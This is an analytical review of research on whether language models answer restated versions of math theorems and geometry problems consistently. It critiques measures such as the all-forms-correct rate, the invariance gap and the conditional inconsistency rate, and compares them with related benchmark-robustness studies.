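Fragile correctness is the share of problems that a model gets right in a given form but wrong in at least one other. For example, Claude Haiku solved 94 of 157 geometry problems when they were stated in ordinary words. It also solved 63 of those in both coordinates and vectors, so the other 31 were fragile. It solved 82 of the 157 in coordinates, 19 of them fragile, and 73 in vectors, 10 of them fragile.

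The 63 problems solved in every form count toward the accuracy on each form, so the all-forms-correct rate cannot exceed the accuracy on the weakest form. Accuracy was lowest on vectors, at 46%, and the all-forms-correct rate was 40%. But high accuracy on every form does not guarantee a high all-forms-correct rate. The imaginary model B from the first section had 80% accuracy on each of its five forms but solved no problem in all five.

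Adding another form of a theorem can turn a robust success into a fragile one, but never the reverse, so the all-forms-correct rate can only stay the same or fall as a tester adds forms. Comparing a rate based on three forms with one based on seven is therefore misleading, even for the same model.

### What chance predicts

A model with random errors is a useful reference point between these limits. If it answers each form correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it answers all k forms correctly with probability pᵏ.

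Thomas and Thomas use k = 6, roughly the average number of restatements per theorem, which gives predictions of about 40% for Claude Haiku (0.86⁶) and 80% for DeepSeek V3 (0.964⁶). Counting the canonical form as well lowers these predictions to about 33% and 76%. Either way, random errors alone would separate the two models by at least 40 points, more than the 32 points observed.

The formula treats every theorem as having the same number of forms. Thomas and Thomas avoided that simplification with a permutation test. For each model, they shuffled the right and wrong answers across all the questions and recalculated the all-forms-correct rate. They did this 10,000 times. Shuffling keeps the number of errors the same but removes any connection between errors on the same theorem.

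The shuffled answers gave a spread of 40.3 points between the models, compared with the actual 32.0. On average, the actual rates were about 9 points higher than the shuffled ones. The difference was statistically significant for six of the eight models in this analysis. The simple formula shows much the same pattern:

| Model | Predicted rate (p⁶) | Actual rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
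| DeepSeek V3 | 80% | 82% | 2 |
| o4-mini | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 80% | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 82% | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70% | 78% | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 74% | 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 65% | 78% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55% | 66% | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40% | 50% | 10 |

The actual rates are higher because errors cluster. A model that gets one form of a theorem wrong is more likely to get another form wrong too. Claude Haiku's 51 errors would have affected 30 or more theorems if they had been scattered at random, but they affected only 25, which left more theorems with no errors.

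Clustered errors therefore make a model more consistent than randomly distributed errors would. If a model has 80% accuracy and each theorem has five forms, random errors would leave all five forms correct for 33% of theorems. The rate is 80% for model A from the first section, whose errors all fall on two theorems, and zero for model B, whose errors are spread across as many theorems as possible.

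Thomas and Thomas present the clustering as the part of their result that isn't mechanical. That is fair, but the clustering has an ordinary explanation, which is that some theorems are harder than others. A model that hasn't learned a theorem, or that treats √−1 as undefined, will probably reject several versions of the statement. Shuffling the errors across all theorems removes these differences, so errors on almost any test with both easy and hard questions should cluster more than the shuffling predicts.

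The effect is much stronger in the geometry data, where the problems vary more in difficulty. Multiplying Claude Haiku's accuracies on the three forms predicts that it would solve about 23 of the 157 problems in every form, but it solved 63. The same calculation predicts a mixture of right and wrong answers on about 118 problems, but only 41 had one.

Compounding alone would produce a gap larger than the 32 points between Claude Haiku and DeepSeek V3, and clustering reduces it. Thomas and Thomas described the gap as "invisible to standard benchmarks" in a May 2026 abstract, but in their revised paper they call it mostly mechanical.

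Compounding still matters for much more accurate models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on groups of four closely related, easy questions. The questions in a group are variants rather than restatements, so their correct answers can differ. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% on a measure that requires consistent success across a group. If the four answers were independent, models with those accuracies would get all four right 85% to 92% of the time, so compounding alone could produce a drop of about that size.

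### Which accuracy compounds

The 86% accuracy used to predict Claude Haiku's rate covers all 366 questions. A benchmark with one wording per theorem would contain only the 50 canonical questions, and Claude Haiku did much better on those. The flip percentages that Thomas and Thomas report for it are consistent with 48 correct answers on the canonical questions, or 96%. Its accuracy on the restatements was only about 84%.

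Someone who knew only the 96% accuracy would have predicted an all-forms-correct rate of 0.96⁶, or 78%, but the actual rate was 50%. The compounding argument works only with an accuracy that includes the restatements, which a standard benchmark doesn't measure. Faulty restatements can explain at most three or four points of the drop from 96% to 84%, since the audit flagged only 11 of them.

Other researchers have also found canonical wordings easier than restatements, though usually by less. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions from four benchmarks, including GSM8K. On GSM8K, every model's average accuracy across wordings was 3 to 6 points lower than its accuracy on the original. GPT-4.1 fell from 94.0% to 89.7%. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues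 (2025) gave 34 models five rewordings of each question from six multiple-choice benchmarks. Scores also fell, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable.

A benchmark score can therefore be a reasonable guide to which model is better and still overstate how well each one handles other wordings.

### The invariance gap

Thomas and Thomas also propose a measure called the invariance gap. If a model gets a share p of a theorem's forms right, its gap for that theorem is √(p(1 − p)). This is the standard deviation of the answers, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. It is zero if the answers are all right or all wrong, and it peaks at 0.5 when half are right.

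For a theorem with seven forms, one error gives a gap of 0.35, two errors give 0.45 and three give 0.49. Seven errors bring it back to zero. Averaged over the 50 theorems, the gap ranged from 0.069 for DeepSeek V3 to 0.194 for Claude Haiku.

Across the nine models, the average gap had a correlation of −0.965 with accuracy, where −1 would be a perfect straight line. Thomas and Thomas point out that this is a consequence of the formula, not a discovery that more accurate models are also more consistent. These models get most theorems right in every form, and most of the others wrong in only a few. In this range, each additional theorem with an error both raises the average gap and lowers accuracy.

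The formula doesn't guarantee the correlation. Models A and B both have 80% accuracy, yet A's average gap is zero and B's is 0.4. But if each theorem has the same number of forms, the formula does limit the average gap to at most √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's overall accuracy. That limit is 0.19 for DeepSeek V3 and 0.35 for Claude Haiku. The correlation is strong when the models' errors cluster to a similar degree, because their gaps then rise and fall with the limit.

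The formula also helps explain why the correlation weakened on harder material. Thomas and Thomas gave the same models 811 questions about 100 theorems that a program had extracted from Mathlib. Accuracy ranged from 38% to 81%, and the correlation was only −0.415, which is not statistically significant with nine models. Thomas and Thomas conclude that the relation between accuracy and consistency depends on difficulty, and call this their most important structural finding.

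A simpler explanation is that the curve is nearly flat in this range. The limit on the average gap is 0.49 at 38% accuracy, 0.50 at 50% and 0.39 at 81%. Below 50%, the limit falls as accuracy falls. The formula makes a strong correlation likely for accurate models and a weak one likely here, so neither correlation is much evidence of how the models handle wording.

### Theorems with mixed answers

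Claude Haiku answered every form correctly for 50% of the theorems. It gave mixed answers on most of the others and answered every form incorrectly on the rest.

Claude Haiku's 51 or so errors fell on 25 theorems. A theorem it got wrong in every form would account for about seven of those errors, and each of the other affected theorems accounts for at least one. It can therefore have gotten at most four or five theorems wrong in every form. The other 20 or more, at least 40% of the 50 theorems, must have received mixed answers.

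The geometry test gives a very different result for the same model. Jawandhia and colleagues found that Claude Haiku got at least one of the three forms wrong for 94 of the 157 problems (60%). But it got all three forms wrong for 53 of these, and only 41 problems (26%) had a mix of right and wrong answers. Treating the 60% as the inconsistency rate would more than double the true figure.

The model was not consistent on all of those 53 problems either. It gave the same wrong answer three times on about 36 of them, which are the 23% from the first section. On the other 17, its wrong answers differed. True-or-false questions cannot show this difference, because each has only one wrong answer.

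Most of a model's errors can be consistent. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), 1,213 of 2,014 errors came from cases in which the model's answers were highly consistent. In 77.7% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to all three variants of the question.

The share of problems that a model answers both correctly and incorrectly, depending on the form, is the any-form-correct rate (the share it gets right in at least one form) minus the all-forms-correct rate. Faghih and colleagues report both rates. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, the difference was 15%, although the model's accuracy on the original wording was 94.0%. For Qwen-3 0.6B, a very small model with 62.7% accuracy, it was 48%.

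Faghih and colleagues interpret the any-form-correct rate as an upper estimate of what a model knows but doesn't always retrieve. This is plausible for numerical answers, since a lucky guess is unlikely. The interpretation would not hold for true-or-false questions, because someone who flips a coin for each of seven forms gets at least one right 99% of the time.

They also observe that the difference between the two rates is largest for models with middling accuracy, and they infer that these models have knowledge but retrieve it unreliably. Independent errors would produce the same pattern by chance. The expected share of mixed results would then be 1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is highest when p is one half and falls to zero when p is 0 or 1.

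Mixed results can be common even when average accuracy stays the same. On problems from the MATH benchmark, GPT-4o scored 79.2% both on the original wording and when graded by its majority answer across all wordings. Yet the two verdicts differed on 9.7% of the problems. As many problems changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so the total stayed the same.

Errors in the rewordings also compound. Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write the rewordings and then check them, with a second program testing whether each version implied the other. Human annotators agreed that the meaning was the same for 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs, depending on the benchmark. If 2% of rewordings are faulty and each problem has five, about 10% of problems have at least one faulty rewording. If 8% are faulty, about 34% of problems do. Faghih and colleagues report that a stricter check with several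 judges did not change their conclusions. Still, a small share of faulty rewordings can create a large share of mixed results, and adding more rewordings per problem makes this worse.

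## Flips on theorems the model already answers correctly

The all-forms-correct rate penalizes a model for theorems it gets wrong in every wording. Thomas and Thomas introduced the conditional inconsistency rate (CIR) to leave such theorems out. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Ask the model the canonical form of every theorem, and keep only the theorems it gets right.
2. Remove the restatements that the audit flagged as possibly faulty.
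3. Ask the model the remaining restatements of the theorems it got right.
4. Divide the number of theorems with at least one flip by the number kept in step 1.

Of the two imaginary models in the first section, A has a CIR of 0% because it never flips, and B has a CIR of 100% because it flips on every theorem it gets right in canonical form.

Thomas and Thomas treat a correct answer to the canonical form as evidence that the model knows the theorem. They argue that CIR therefore rules out difficulty as an explanation for flips and answers the objection about compounding errors. Neither claim is quite right, although the differences they found between models are large.

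### Theorems that every model gets right

Each model answers a different set of canonical forms correctly, so two models' flip rates could cover different theorems. Thomas and Thomas therefore compared the models on the 43 theorems (of the original 50) that all of them answered correctly in canonical form. DeepSeek V3 flipped on two of these (4.7%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 18 (41.9%). Both models would score 100% on a benchmark of just the 43 canonical forms.

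They repeated the comparison on their full set of 103 theorems, where every model got 84 canonical forms right. DeepSeek V3 flipped on eight of the 84 (9.5%) and Claude Haiku on 35 (41.7%).

Only 41 of the 84 theorems are new, because the larger set includes the original 50. If the answers on the first 43 stayed the same, DeepSeek V3 flipped on six of the new ones (15%) and Claude Haiku on 17 (41%). That gap is still large, but it is about threefold, compared with ninefold on the first 43. The ninefold figure is imprecise because it depends on only two flips by DeepSeek V3, and a third flip would have reduced it to sixfold.

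### Whether a correct answer shows knowledge

On a true-or-false question, a model can give the right answer by chance. Suppose a model answers correctly on 80 out of 100 theorems in any wording and guesses at random on the other 20. It will get about ten of those 20 right in canonical form, so those ten count as known. With six restatements each, nearly all of the ten will have at least one wrong answer. The model's CIR will be about 11% (ten out of 90), even though it flips only on theorems where it guesses. Most of the models in the study have rates not far from this.

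Using the same 43 theorems for every model does not solve the problem, because a theorem may be harder for one model than for another. A theorem that is easy for DeepSeek V3 might be one that Claude Haiku only just gets right.

Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, tested whether a model's inconsistency still depends on difficulty when it has already answered a problem correctly. They took 500 competition problems from each of two collections, HARP and E2H-AMC, and reworded each problem in seven ways, including reordering the premises, presenting the problem as a dialogue and translating it into Chinese. They measured a problem's difficulty for a model by the share of seven other models that got it wrong, and the model's inconsistency on that problem by the share of pairs of rewordings to which it gave different answers.

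Models answered harder problems less consistently, with average rank correlations between difficulty and inconsistency of 0.532 on HARP and 0.557 on E2H-AMC. When Bao and colleagues kept only the problems that the model had answered correctly in the original wording, the correlations were 0.423 and 0.550. This restriction reduced the correlation by about a fifth on HARP and barely changed it on E2H-AMC.

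In one HARP problem, for example, Qwen3-8B had to solve an equation involving a complex number. It chose the correct option, E, in the original wording. On the seven rewordings, it chose E twice and A three times, and twice gave no answer the program could read. Three quarters of the reference models got this problem wrong.

Bao and colleagues count missing answers as disagreements, which may strengthen the correlation if models run out of space more often on hard problems. Even so, difficulty still seems to matter when a model's first answer is correct.

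In the opposite case, Qwen3-8B got the original wording of an easy problem about √(x + 2) = 2 wrong but answered all seven rewordings correctly. CIR would leave this problem out because it counts only problems that the model answers correctly in their original wording.

A stricter version of CIR could count a theorem as known only if the model answers several wordings correctly, and then test for flips on the remaining wordings. This would exclude most lucky guesses, but also some theorems on which the model is sensitive to wording.

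### Compounding over the restatements

CIR counts only theorems whose canonical statement the model answers correctly, so flips can come only from the restatements. The model still has to get all of them right to avoid a flip. If it gets each restatement wrong with probability e, independently of the others, its expected CIR with six restatements is 1 − (1 − e)⁶.

Working backwards, Claude Haiku's 41.9% corresponds to an error rate of about 8.7% per restatement, and DeepSeek V3's 4.7% to about 0.8%. The same two error rates would give very different CIRs if the researchers had written more restatements or fewer:

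| Restatements per theorem | CIR with 0.8% error | CIR with 8.7% error | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 8.7% | 8 |
| 3 | 2.4% | 24% | 21 |
| 6 | 4.7% | 42% | 37 |
| 12 | 9% | 66% | 57 |
| 20 | 15% | 84% | 69 |

Compounding therefore accounts for much of the 37-point gap, but the models would still differ without it. Claude Haiku's error rate of 8.7% is about ten times as high as 0.8%, so it would flip more often even with a single restatement. These error rates are rough because a model's errors can cluster on the same theorem, which makes its actual error rate per restatement higher than the formula implies.

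The number of flips also depends on how many wrong answers a theorem needs before it counts as flipped. Faghih and colleagues tested GPT-4o on rewordings of GSM8K problems that it had solved in their original wording. One of their tables reports a mix of right and wrong answers on 27.0% of these problems, though another implies at most about 17.5%. But only 2.0% of the problems had mostly wrong answers.

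### Whether CIR is independent of accuracy

In an abstract for a workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference, Thomas and Thomas describe CIR as "largely orthogonal to accuracy", which would mean that a model's accuracy is a poor predictor of its CIR. In the full paper, they write instead that CIR still tracks capability and that its advantage is control over difficulty.

Both versions report a rank correlation of −0.57 between CIR and accuracy on the canonical forms, so more accurate models tended to flip less. The correlation was −0.59 on the larger set. The all-forms-correct rate correlates only slightly more strongly with canonical accuracy, at +0.65, so it should also count as nearly independent of accuracy if CIR does.

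According to the abstract, the negative correlation shows that CIR doesn't just measure difficulty. But we would expect a negative correlation if less accurate models have learned the theorems less securely. With at most nine models, a correlation of −0.57 is also too weak to be statistically significant, so it is poor evidence for either interpretation.

Canonical accuracy also varies little here. The published CIR percentages imply that eight models got between 47 and 50 of the 50 canonical forms right. Claude Haiku got 48, one more than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet. A benchmark with only the canonical wordings would have ranked Claude Haiku slightly above those two models, even though they flip much less often.

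That is good evidence against relying on a single wording, but it doesn't make CIR independent of accuracy in general. Thomas and Thomas report that accuracy on the 43 shared theorems ranged from 87% to 97% when they included the restatements. The ICML abstract calls accuracy on these theorems "identical by construction", but that is true only of the canonical forms. Measuring accuracy on the restatements would also have revealed a large difference between the models.

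### Systematic and random flips

A single wrong answer to a restatement could be due to chance, so Thomas and Thomas asked each question eight times at temperature 0.7. They call a flip systematic if at most two of the eight answers are right, and stochastic, or random, if three to five are right. Six or more right answers count as no flip.

Claude Haiku had a systematic flip on 35.4% of the theorems it knew, by the paper's definition of knowing, and a flip of either kind on 37.5%. The figures for Claude Sonnet were 10.6% and 12.8%. For each model, the two figures differ by only one theorem. Most of the flips are therefore reproducible, and asking the question again would usually give the same wrong answer.

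The rule for classifying flips somewhat favors this conclusion. It counts a theorem as a systematic flip if the model gets at most two of eight answers right on at least one restatement. A model that answers at random has about a 14% chance of doing this on a given restatement, and a 61% chance of doing it at least once across six restatements. The "systematic" label is therefore more reliable for a single restatement than for a theorem with six.

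Comparing rewording with plain repetition is still a sensible precaution. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) compares reordering the answer options in multiple-choice questions with repeating the questions unchanged. Only one model, gpt-6-luna, changed its answers clearly more often when the options were reordered than when the question was repeated.

A model that has not learned whether a theorem is true may still consistently accept one wording of it and reject another, so a systematic flip also does not prove that the model has learned the theorem.

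The table gives the rates for the eight models in this part of the study. The percentages and intervals are as published, and the counts are calculated from them and from the all-forms-correct rates in the previous section.

| Model | Canonical forms right, of 50 | Theorems with a flip, all restatements | Theorems with a flip, flagged restatements removed | CIR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
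| DeepSeek V3 | 50 | 9 | 2 | 4.0% | 0–10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49 | 9 | 4 | 8.2% | 2.0–16.3% |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 6 | 4 | 8.5% | 2.1–17.0% |
| o4-mini | 50 | 10 | 5 | 10.0% | 2.0–20.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47 | 8 | 5 | 10.6% | 2.1–21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47 | 10 | 5 | 10.6% | 2.1–19.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 49 | 10 | 9 | 18.4% | 8.2–30.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48 | 23 | 17 | 35.4% | 22.9–50.0% |

The last three columns count only systematic flips, except for o4-mini and DeepSeek R1. These two reasoning models have no usable temperature setting, so their rates come from one answer per question and include every flip.

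The two columns of flips differ mainly because the audit removed some restatements, although the stricter definition of a flip may also contribute. DeepSeek V3 is the most affected. It flipped on nine theorems with all restatements included, about as many as most of the other models, but on only two after the removal. Claude Haiku's flip rate was less than three times DeepSeek V3's before the removal and nine times DeepSeek V3's after it.

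Removing the restatements that most of the models get wrong also removes the errors they share, leaving the less common ones. DeepSeek V3 apparently made mostly shared errors. Removing the restatements is correct if they were faulty, but if some of the six borderline ones were sound, DeepSeek V3's rate is too low.

### How many theorems a comparison needs

The intervals in the table overlap heavily for the six models between 8% and 18%. Thomas and Thomas say these models cannot be ranked on 50 theorems, and they found no significant difference between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet.

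They also say that Claude Haiku's interval does not overlap with that of any other model. This is true for six of the other seven, but Claude Haiku's interval begins at 22.9% and DeepSeek R1's extends to 30.6%, so those two overlap. Their flip rates differ by 17 points, with a margin of error of about 17 points if one treats the results as independent samples. Claude Haiku probably flips more often than DeepSeek R1, but the evidence is borderline.

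For anyone planning a similar test, Thomas and Thomas estimated how uncertain an all-forms-correct rate of 75% would be with different numbers of theorems:

| Theorems | Margin of error | Differences it can detect, according to Thomas and Thomas |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±18 points | too imprecise to be useful |
| 50 | ±12 points | 20 points or more |
| 100 | ±8 points | 15 points or more |
| 200 | ±6 points | 10 points or more |

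Halving the margin takes four times as many theorems, because the margin shrinks with the square root of their number. Asking each question eight times makes the result for each theorem more reliable, but it doesn't add theorems. Distinguishing GPT-4o's 8.5% from Claude Sonnet's 10.6% would take roughly 1,500 theorems per model by the usual formula for independent samples. Testing both models on the same theorems could reduce that number if the models tend to flip on the same ones.

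These margins account only for the choice of theorems. Using different restatements, or changing which ones are removed, could shift a rate by more than its margin, as it did for DeepSeek V3.

### True theorems and their false siblings

Because every theorem in *FormInv* is true, a low CIR could also come from a tendency to answer "true".

To check whether the models simply agree with every statement, Thomas and Thomas used the 50 false versions described in the first section, which they call false siblings. Each sibling has a counterexample, and a computer verified 17 of the counterexamples. With rewordings of the true and false versions, the test had 316 true and 350 false items. Claude Sonnet's balanced accuracy was 93.2% and Claude Haiku's was 89.3%, so neither model simply agrees with everything.

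Both models were more consistent on the false statements:

| Measure | Claude Sonnet, true | Claude Sonnet, false | Claude Haiku, true | Claude Haiku, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-forms-correct rate | 74% | 86% | 50% | 82% |
| CIR | 12.8% | 6.7% | 39.6% | 14.6% |

For false statements, CIR is the share that a model rejects in the canonical form but accepts in some other wording. Thomas and Thomas conclude that rewording more often makes a model reject a theorem it had accepted than accept a falsehood it had rejected. This fairly describes the results for these two models, but the cause is uncertain.

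The models may tend to answer "false" when they are unsure. This would produce more errors on true statements and fewer on false ones, even if the models had no special difficulty recognizing a familiar theorem.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found a similar tendency in five models, including GPT-4o, using English legal texts and one-word answers. Some questions offered a choice between two labels, such as "valid" and "void", and others asked whether the first label was correct. The models rejected the first label more often when asked the second type of question, with rejections rising by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

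The models seem to be biased towards rejecting the suggested label, even when this requires answering "yes". Braun concludes that they are biased towards the word "no", whatever it means, but the results for questions of the form "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" suggest otherwise. When GPT-4o had a choice of two labels, it chose the first 2,129 times out of 3,394. If it had been consistent, it would have answered "no" to the "disagree" question 2,129 times, but it did so only 1,476 times. If the tendency to reject what is suggested also affects mathematical statements, it could explain at least part of the asymmetry.

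Faulty rewordings could also contribute, because they are more likely to change the correct answer for true theorems than for false statements. A careless change can easily make a true theorem false, as happened when GPT-4o added false converses, but a false statement usually stays false. The audit removed some faulty rewordings of true theorems but may have missed others.

The restatements also had different writers. GPT-4o wrote those of the true theorems and Claude wrote those of the false ones, so any difference in how clearly the two models write affects the comparison. Both tested models are versions of Claude. Thomas and Thomas say that using another model rules out an effect of the writer, but that would require each model to have written both kinds of restatement.

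The full control also leaves out DeepSeek V3, the model with the lowest CIR. An earlier pilot tested it and seven other models on five plainly false statements, such as "every integer from 2 upwards is prime" and "x² > 0 for every real x", each written in five forms. DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini rejected all 25, Claude Haiku rejected 92% and GPT-4o 84%. DeepSeek V3 rejected 68%, the lowest share of any model.

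The pilot does not show the same asymmetry across all the models, contrary to what Thomas and Thomas say. DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o each rejected every form of three of the five false statements (60%), whereas both got every form right for 82% of the true theorems. Five statements are too few for a firm conclusion, but a tendency to answer "true" may partly explain DeepSeek V3's low CIR. Testing a full set of false siblings would settle whether it does.

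### Answers without written working

The 20-token limit kept most of the non-reasoning models from writing out a definition, trying an example or checking a special case before answering, so their CIR reflects quick judgments. A model that rejects an unfamiliar definition of a prime number under this limit might recognize it if it could write a few lines first.

The two reasoning models had enough tokens to do all of this, but o4-mini still flipped on 10.0% of theorems and DeepSeek R1 on 18.4%. Thomas and Thomas infer that reasoning alone does not make a model consistent. The results support this, but they don't show how much reasoning helps, because the reasoning models differ from the others in many ways besides the token limit. Reasoning could even cause some flips on these questions, because a model that thinks longer about √x ≥ 0 has more opportunity to notice that √x is not a real number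 when x is negative.

On the 100 harder theorems from Mathlib, the two reasoning models had the lowest average invariance gaps of the nine models, at 0.173 and 0.176, followed by DeepSeek V3 at 0.199. Thomas and Thomas suggest that reasoning helps when the theorems are hard enough to require it. That seems plausible, although the gap also depends on accuracy.

A better comparison uses the same model with and without reasoning. Faghih and colleagues did this with six sizes of Qwen-3 on GSM8K. They counted a flip when the model solved the original problem but most of its answers across the wordings were wrong. Reasoning reduced the smallest model's flip rate from 16.0% to 7.6%. The largest model's rate fell only from 3.2% to 2.5%, and the 14B model's rate stayed at 2.5%.

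## Which restatements change the answer

Researchers have tested changes that range from a single word to a different branch of mathematics. Thomas and Thomas tested the smallest ones, and their eight families had these failure rates on the set of 50 theorems:

| Family | Restatements | Claude Sonnet errors | GPT-4o errors | GPT-4o-mini errors | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connective | 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 22.2% |
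| Unpacked definition | 50 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 8.7% |
| Comparison order | 12 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 8.3% |
| Equivalent concept | 50 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 7.3% |
| Surface wording | 50 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5.3% |
| Active and passive | 45 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5.2% |
| Quantifier | 50 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4.0% |
| Notation | 50 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4.0% |

The rates are as published, and the counts are calculated from the published percentages. Thomas and Thomas describe the rates as averages over four models, the three in the table and DeepSeek V3. But an average of 8.7% over four models would require 17.4 errors in 200 answers, while the three models in the table made 13 errors in 150 answers, which is 8.7%.

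A failure in this table is any wrong answer, even if the model also gets the canonical form wrong. Each of the three models got about three of the 50 canonical forms wrong (6%), for a total of about nine errors. Changing the quantifier or the notation therefore produced no more errors than the canonical forms did, while unpacking definitions produced 13. On average, small changes in wording hardly make the theorems harder for these three models. Flips still occur, because a model can fail on a restatement of one theorem and on the canonical form of another. Claude Haiku is an exception, with accuracy about 12 points lower on the restatements.

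The connective family appears to have a much higher failure rate than the rest, but its rate comes from only nine restatements, some of them faulty. Thomas and Thomas report that removing the seven faulty ones lowers the rate from 22.2% to about 11%. That cannot be right for this set, because only two restatements would remain, and a model's failure rate on them could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The seven came from a sample of 15, so some of them must belong to the full set of 103 theorems, which has 26 connective restatements.

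Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini both rejected the false claim that a number divides a sum if and only if it divides each part, so one of the two "errors" counted against each model was probably a correct answer. Without it, each model would have one error in nine questions, a rate of 11%. The connective family may still be the hardest, but nine questions are too few to show it.

Some restatements that replaced a logical connective with an equivalent one also caused failures, particularly those with "precisely if" or "just in case". Logicians use "just in case" to mean "if and only if", but most people take it to mean "as a precaution", and a theorem read that way makes no sense.

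### Two misread sentences

One of the theorems is that every natural number divides 0. GPT-4o accepted that wording but answered "false" to "Does zero have every natural number as a divisor?" Thomas and Thomas think it confused "n is a divisor of 0" with "0 is a divisor of n", which is false for any positive n. Elsewhere they suggest that it read a passive version of the theorem as 0 ÷ n. But that reading is correct and should have led to the answer "true", since 0 ÷ n is 0 for every positive n.

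The case n = 0 is debatable because some people would not call 0 a divisor of anything. But GPT-4o accepted two other wordings that include the same case, so its answers were inconsistent under either convention.

The other example is the theorem that n mod n is 0. Claude Sonnet rejected a restatement that asked whether every natural number has "a modulus of zero" when divided by itself. Thomas and Thomas point out that "modulus" can mean an absolute value as well as a remainder. In number theory it usually means the divisor, such as the 12 in clock arithmetic. For a positive number n, the modulus is zero only if the word means "remainder", the least standard of the three meanings, so a mathematician might well have answered "false" too.

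The two examples need different fixes. GPT-4o seems to have failed to recognize a familiar fact, while the other question needs a better word than "modulus".

### Claude Sonnet against GPT-4o

Thomas and Thomas report that when a restatement reverses an inequality, Claude Sonnet fails 16.7% of the time and GPT-4o never fails. When a restatement unpacks a definition, GPT-4o fails more often, at 10.0% compared with 6.0% for Claude Sonnet. Out of nine models, Claude Sonnet ranks seventh on inequalities and third on definitions, while GPT-4o ranks joint first on inequalities and seventh on definitions.

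Each of these differences is two answers. Claude Sonnet got two of the 12 reversed inequalities wrong, and GPT-4o got none wrong. On the 50 definitions, Claude Sonnet made three errors and GPT-4o made five. If two models are equally prone to error and there are exactly two questions that only one of them fails, the same model will fail both half the time. The inequality result could therefore easily be chance, and the definitions result is no stronger evidence that the models differ.

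On the full set of 103 theorems, Claude Sonnet failed on two of the 24 reversed inequalities (8.3%). If its answers to the first 12 didn't change, it got all 12 new ones right. One of its two errors was on √x ≥ 0, where doubt about negative numbers could explain the answer. A model that generally judged inequalities by which expression comes first, as Thomas and Thomas suggest, would fail on many more than two in 24.

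Thomas and Thomas also compare the rankings of the nine models for all 28 pairs of families. They use Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. It ranges from 0.06 to 0.84 on the 50 theorems and from 0.00 to 0.91 on all 103, so no pair of families reverses the ranking as a whole. They advise caution about the lowest values, which involve the two smallest families, where a single answer can move a model several places.

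As further evidence that models have different weaknesses, the paper counts 86 pairwise disagreements among four models, where one model answers a question correctly and another gets it wrong. The four models gave about 80 wrong answers in total. If no two had failed on the same question, there would have been about 240 disagreements, three for each wrong answer. The count of 86 implies that the models mostly failed on the same questions, some of which were probably faulty restatements that they were right to reject.

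### How the choice of families fixes a ranking

No model in the study had the lowest failure rate in all eight families. Thomas and Thomas conclude that whoever chooses the families for a benchmark also determines its ranking, perhaps without realizing it. They call this a "No-Free-Benchmark" result.

The ranking of Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o depends on how a benchmark weights the questions, even when their answers stay the same. Each model made five errors across the 12 inequalities and 50 definitions, so a benchmark that counts every question equally would rate them as equal. One that averages the failure rates of the two families would rank GPT-4o higher, with 5.0% against Claude Sonnet's 11.3%. One that uses only the definitions would rank Claude Sonnet higher.

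The choice of weights can change which model ranks first whenever different models lead in different families. If one model were best in every family, it would rank first under any weights. But in a family of nine or 12 questions, a model can lose the lead through one unlucky answer. With eight families and nine models, even a model that really was best at everything would be unlikely to lead in all of them. Larger families would be needed to tell whether the models' strengths really differ.

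### Harder theorems

The differences between families almost disappeared on the harder set of 100 Mathlib theorems, where all eight had failure rates between 28% and 35%, with connectives at about 32%. Thomas and Thomas conclude that connectives are a particular problem at medium difficulty, but that every kind of change is about equally challenging on hard theorems.

Alternatively, wording may matter less when a model has not learned the theorem. These rates include every wrong answer, so a theorem that a model marks false in every form adds to the failure rate of every family. Counting only the cases where a restatement changes the answer would show whether the restatements themselves cause errors.

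The lowest accuracy of any model on this set was 38%, which is worse than guessing. Since Mathlib's theorems are true, that model must have answered "false" most of the time. It may have tended to answer "false" when a claim was unfamiliar. The English versions might also have left out necessary assumptions.

The average invariance gap rose from 0.101 on the easier theorems to 0.222 on the harder ones, but much of that increase would follow from lower accuracy alone. The gap can be at most about 0.25 at the easier set's average accuracy of 93%, and at most 0.46 at the roughly 69% accuracy that the family failure rates suggest for the harder set. As a share of these limits, the gap rose only from about 40% to 48%.

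Step-by-step reasoning also seems to matter more on this set, where the two reasoning models had smaller gaps than DeepSeek V3. On the easier set, their gaps were slightly larger than DeepSeek V3's, and Thomas and Thomas found no systematic effect of reasoning after accounting for accuracy.

### The same geometry in three forms

Moving a geometry problem into coordinates or vectors changes much more than a word. Jawandhia and colleagues took 158 problems from Indian school textbooks, on lengths, areas, ratios and angles, and gave each to eleven models in all three forms. The models answered once, at temperature 0. The table gives the results in percent:

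| Model | Ordinary words | Coordinates | Vectors | All three correct | Same answer in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77 | 78 | 72 | 66.5 | 78.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 | 53 | 46 | 40.1 | 63.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 | 56 | 45 | 39.2 | 49.4 |
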